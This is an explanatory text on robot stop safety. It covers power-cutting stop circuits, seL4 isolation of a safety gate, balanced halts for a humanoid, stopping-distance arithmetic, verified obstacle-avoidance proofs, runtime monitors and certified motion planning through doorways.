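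Finally, a stop circuit cannot recognise harm that depends on what the robot is holding or whether a person has consented. If the robot slowly hands over a chisel without asking, it breaks no light beam and exceeds no speed limit, so the circuit does not stop it. Human confirmation therefore still depends on the gate and the proof about its code. Cutting the power can also cause harm if the gripper opens and drops the chisel. The Regulation forbids a machine to drop what it holds, so the gripper needs a spring or lock that works without power.

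A verified operating-system kernel can provide similar separation in software. seL4 is a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code follows its specification. Each program receives capabilities, which are unforgeable permissions for particular areas of memory, devices and communication channels. If only the gate holds the capability for the motor connection, the planner can't reach the motors, even if an attacker completely controls the planner. The team can check the cut condition by reading how the system hands out capabilities at start-up, just as the team did with the ROS 2 permission files.

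This isolation depends on correct hardware and a correct initial distribution of capabilities. The hardware must also restrict any device that can write directly to memory, such as a network card. The proof that the planner can't overwrite the gate's memory doesn't show that the gate gets processor time when it needs it, or that the gate's rules are right. seL4 can therefore protect the gate from other software but can't replace the contactors.

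### A robot that falls when it loses power

Cutting power with contactors works well for a wheeled base, which comes to rest on its wheels. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Its safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because conventional machine safety is based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe.

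To find out how far existing methods can go, Siemens researchers built a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up and drops a small cube. A conveyor encloses most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a fail-safe controller sends a stop message over a wireless safety protocol. A program on the robot's computer receives the message and commands the walking software to halt in a balanced stance. The system has no contactors to cut power. If messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer triggers the same halt.

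| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Fail-safe controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a watchdog limit of up to 192 ms |
| Program on the robot processes it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The reported worst case of about 1.1 seconds is consistent with the slowest normal wireless delay, 39 milliseconds. Using the watchdog limit of 192 milliseconds instead gives almost 1.3 seconds, which is the more appropriate figure for a guarantee.

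The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, such as disconnecting the antenna or stopping the controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable stance in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the design can work, but a system that fails 22 per cent of the time would still pass 12 trials in a row about one time in 20. The researchers left measuring stopping distance and false alarms to a later study.

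The delay also affects where the light curtain can go. ISO 13855 assumes a person walks towards the hazard at 1.6 metres per second. In 1.1 seconds, that person covers 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The required distance also includes an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them, and increases if the robot is walking towards the curtain.

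The study's main finding is that engineers can use established methods to certify the system only up to the message leaving the fail-safe controller. Beyond that point, balancing software with no known failure rate replaces the contactors, and the program that passes it the stop message runs on a computer that isn't safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim a performance level for the whole system.

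Stopping more abruptly doesn't necessarily help either, because it can topple the robot. A robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish its step before stopping, so the longest stopping time, which determines the safety distance, depends on the robot's position in its stride. One neural network has been trained to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely. It could trigger the halt while a safe stop is still possible, but its predictions are probabilities and can't guarantee one.

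Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the standing halt to a category 1 stop. Category 2, which leaves the power on, seems closer because the robot needs power for as long as it stands, but an emergency stop is not allowed to be category 2. A humanoid that sat down before cutting its own power would fit category 1, but sitting down safely requires the same balancing software as standing does.

ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. Ding and colleagues wrote in a 2026 study that industrial humanoids still had no dedicated safety standard.

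### Stopping distance at 1.5 metres per second

Even a stop circuit that never fails can act too late. Suppose the workshop robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, 0.2 seconds pass before the brakes act, and the robot then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 metres during the delay and another 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres while braking, so it needs 0.86 metres to stop. If a person is 0.80 metres away when the stop signal begins, the robot hits them before it comes to rest.

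Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 250 millimetres per second, the reduced speed that ISO 10218 allows, the same robot needs less than 7 centimetres to stop. Limiting the speed near people helps much more than making the signal faster, because even with no delay the robot would still need 56 centimetres to stop from 1.5 metres per second.

The calculation also assumes that the robot doesn't speed up during the delay and that the person stands still. The formulas in Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, show what happens without these assumptions:

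| During the 0.2-second delay, the robot... | Person stands still | Person approaches at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.86 m | 2.38 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 1.24 m | 3.08 m |

A planner can therefore make a stop arrive too late, without blocking it, by accelerating at the wrong moment. To prevent this, the gate has to check the distance before it lets the robot accelerate.

### Proving that the robot stops before contact

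Mitsch and colleagues proved such a distance check correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The property they call passive safety means the robot never collides with anything while moving, though someone may still walk into it once it has stopped.

In their model, the robot has three options in each round. It may always brake, and if it is standing still, it may stay there. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than

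`s²/(2b) + V·s/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(s + V))`

Here s is the robot's speed, b its minimum braking power, A its maximum acceleration, V the obstacles' top speed and ε the longest time before the robot can decide again. The first two terms are the distances the robot and the obstacle travel while the robot brakes from its current speed. The last term adds the distance for the delay and for the extra braking needed if the robot speeds up during it.

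The proof uses an invariant, which must hold whenever the robot is moving:

`distance > s²/(2b) + V·s/b`

The invariant holds at the start because the robot is standing still. While the robot brakes, the distance to the obstacle shrinks by at most s + V metres per second and the right-hand side shrinks by exactly that much, so braking preserves the invariant. The stricter check before accelerating ensures the invariant still holds when the robot makes its next decision. While the robot is moving, the right-hand side is positive, so the distance never reaches zero.

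The work also revealed a gap in the dynamic window algorithm, published in 1997. The algorithm chooses speeds from which a robot can brake before the nearest obstacle, but its formula leaves out the reaction time. It would allow the workshop robot to drive at 1.5 metres per second with an obstacle 57 centimetres ahead. Because of the 0.2-second delay, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second.

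The theorem holds for any speeds, delays and braking powers, if the values the team enters are true limits. It assumes that the robot always brakes with at least power b, which it might not do on a floor covered in sawdust. It also assumes that nobody moves faster than V and that the sensors detect every obstacle. The basic model requires exact measurements, though Mitsch and colleagues extended it to cover bounded errors in position, speed and braking. The model describes a vehicle driving forwards in curves, so it doesn't cover the arm or recovery's "back away".

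Passive safety can also be too weak. It still holds if the robot stops with a chisel sticking out and someone walks into the blade. The researchers therefore proved a stronger version in which the robot also leaves moving obstacles enough room to stop. This requires further assumptions about how quickly those obstacles react and brake, which may fail for someone walking backwards with a plank, who might not react at all.

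ModelPlex, a method built on the same prover, checks some of these assumptions while the robot runs. It turns the verified model into a set of inequalities and proves that they match the model. At regular intervals, a monitor uses them to test whether the latest measurements and control decisions fit the model. If the planning software makes the robot accelerate when the distance condition fails, or an obstacle moves faster than V, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as stopping the robot.

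ModelPlex can catch a bad control decision before the robot carries it out. But if an apprentice runs towards the robot at twice the assumed speed, the monitor detects this only after the apprentice has started running, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will stop in time. The monitor also depends on sensor data, so if the scanner misses a glass door, every inequality the monitor checks can hold until the robot hits the door.

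### A certified stop for every planned motion

A wide, rectangular robot in a narrow doorway needs more than a distance to the nearest obstacle, because its corners swing outwards as it turns. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Planning to Stop*, a study from November 2026, present a planner called GeoDiff that returns a motion only with a certificate covering three claims:

- The robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles throughout the motion.
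- The robot can brake without a collision from every point at which the rules allow it to brake.
- When the motion ends, the robot stops within the permitted distance and angle of its goal, whatever combination of allowed errors occurs.

The braking claim matters for a stop button because a person can press it at any time. A check that covers only the planned stop at the end would miss the case where the robot has to brake halfway through a turn, with one corner close to the door frame.

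The certificate divides the motion into short intervals with no gaps between them. For each interval, a verifier checks an area large enough to contain every position the robot could occupy, including while it brakes. It also checks that each part of the motion ends in a state from which the next part may begin. If only the final stop falls outside the goal, GeoDiff may shift the last part of the route slightly, but the new motion must pass all the checks again.

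The researchers tested GeoDiff on doorways taken from floor plans, using a robot body measuring 90 by 62 centimetres. The robot had to pass through the door, turn and stop within 5 centimetres of its goal. With doors scaled to a typical width of 90 centimetres and 15 seconds of computing time, GeoDiff certified motions for 61 of 139 tasks. A simpler version that didn't make such repairs or reuse repeated calculations certified 44. When the permitted error rose to 15 centimetres, GeoDiff certified 102.

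A conventional route planner found routes for 119 of the 139 tasks, but only 13 of them received certificates after conversion to GeoDiff's format. The conversion changed some of the routes, so the other 106 weren't necessarily dangerous. Still, the difference shows that finding a route proves little about whether the robot can stop.

The planner may fail to produce a certificate because it ran out of time, even when a safe motion exists. A robot that is standing still can then stay where it is. But if the robot in the workshop refused more than half of its errands, someone would be tempted to switch the certificates off. The team could reduce refusals by widening the doorways, accepting a less precise stopping position or giving the planner more time.

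The guarantee holds only if the map includes all the space that obstacles might occupy until the motion ends, and if delays, steering errors and braking stay within the stated limits. An apprentice who steps into the doorway after the map was made violates the first condition unless the map included that space as possibly occupied. Zheng and colleagues proved on paper that the checks are sufficient, but the verifier program has no machine-checked proof.

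The braking limits must also match the stop that the robot performs. A certificate based on the motors braking at 2 metres per second squared covers a category 1 stop that achieves this rate. In a category 0 stop, the wheels lose power, so the robot may coast further or drift off its planned curve. The workshop team would have to measure both kinds of stop, with the heaviest tool in the gripper and sawdust on the floor, and use limits that cover the worse result.
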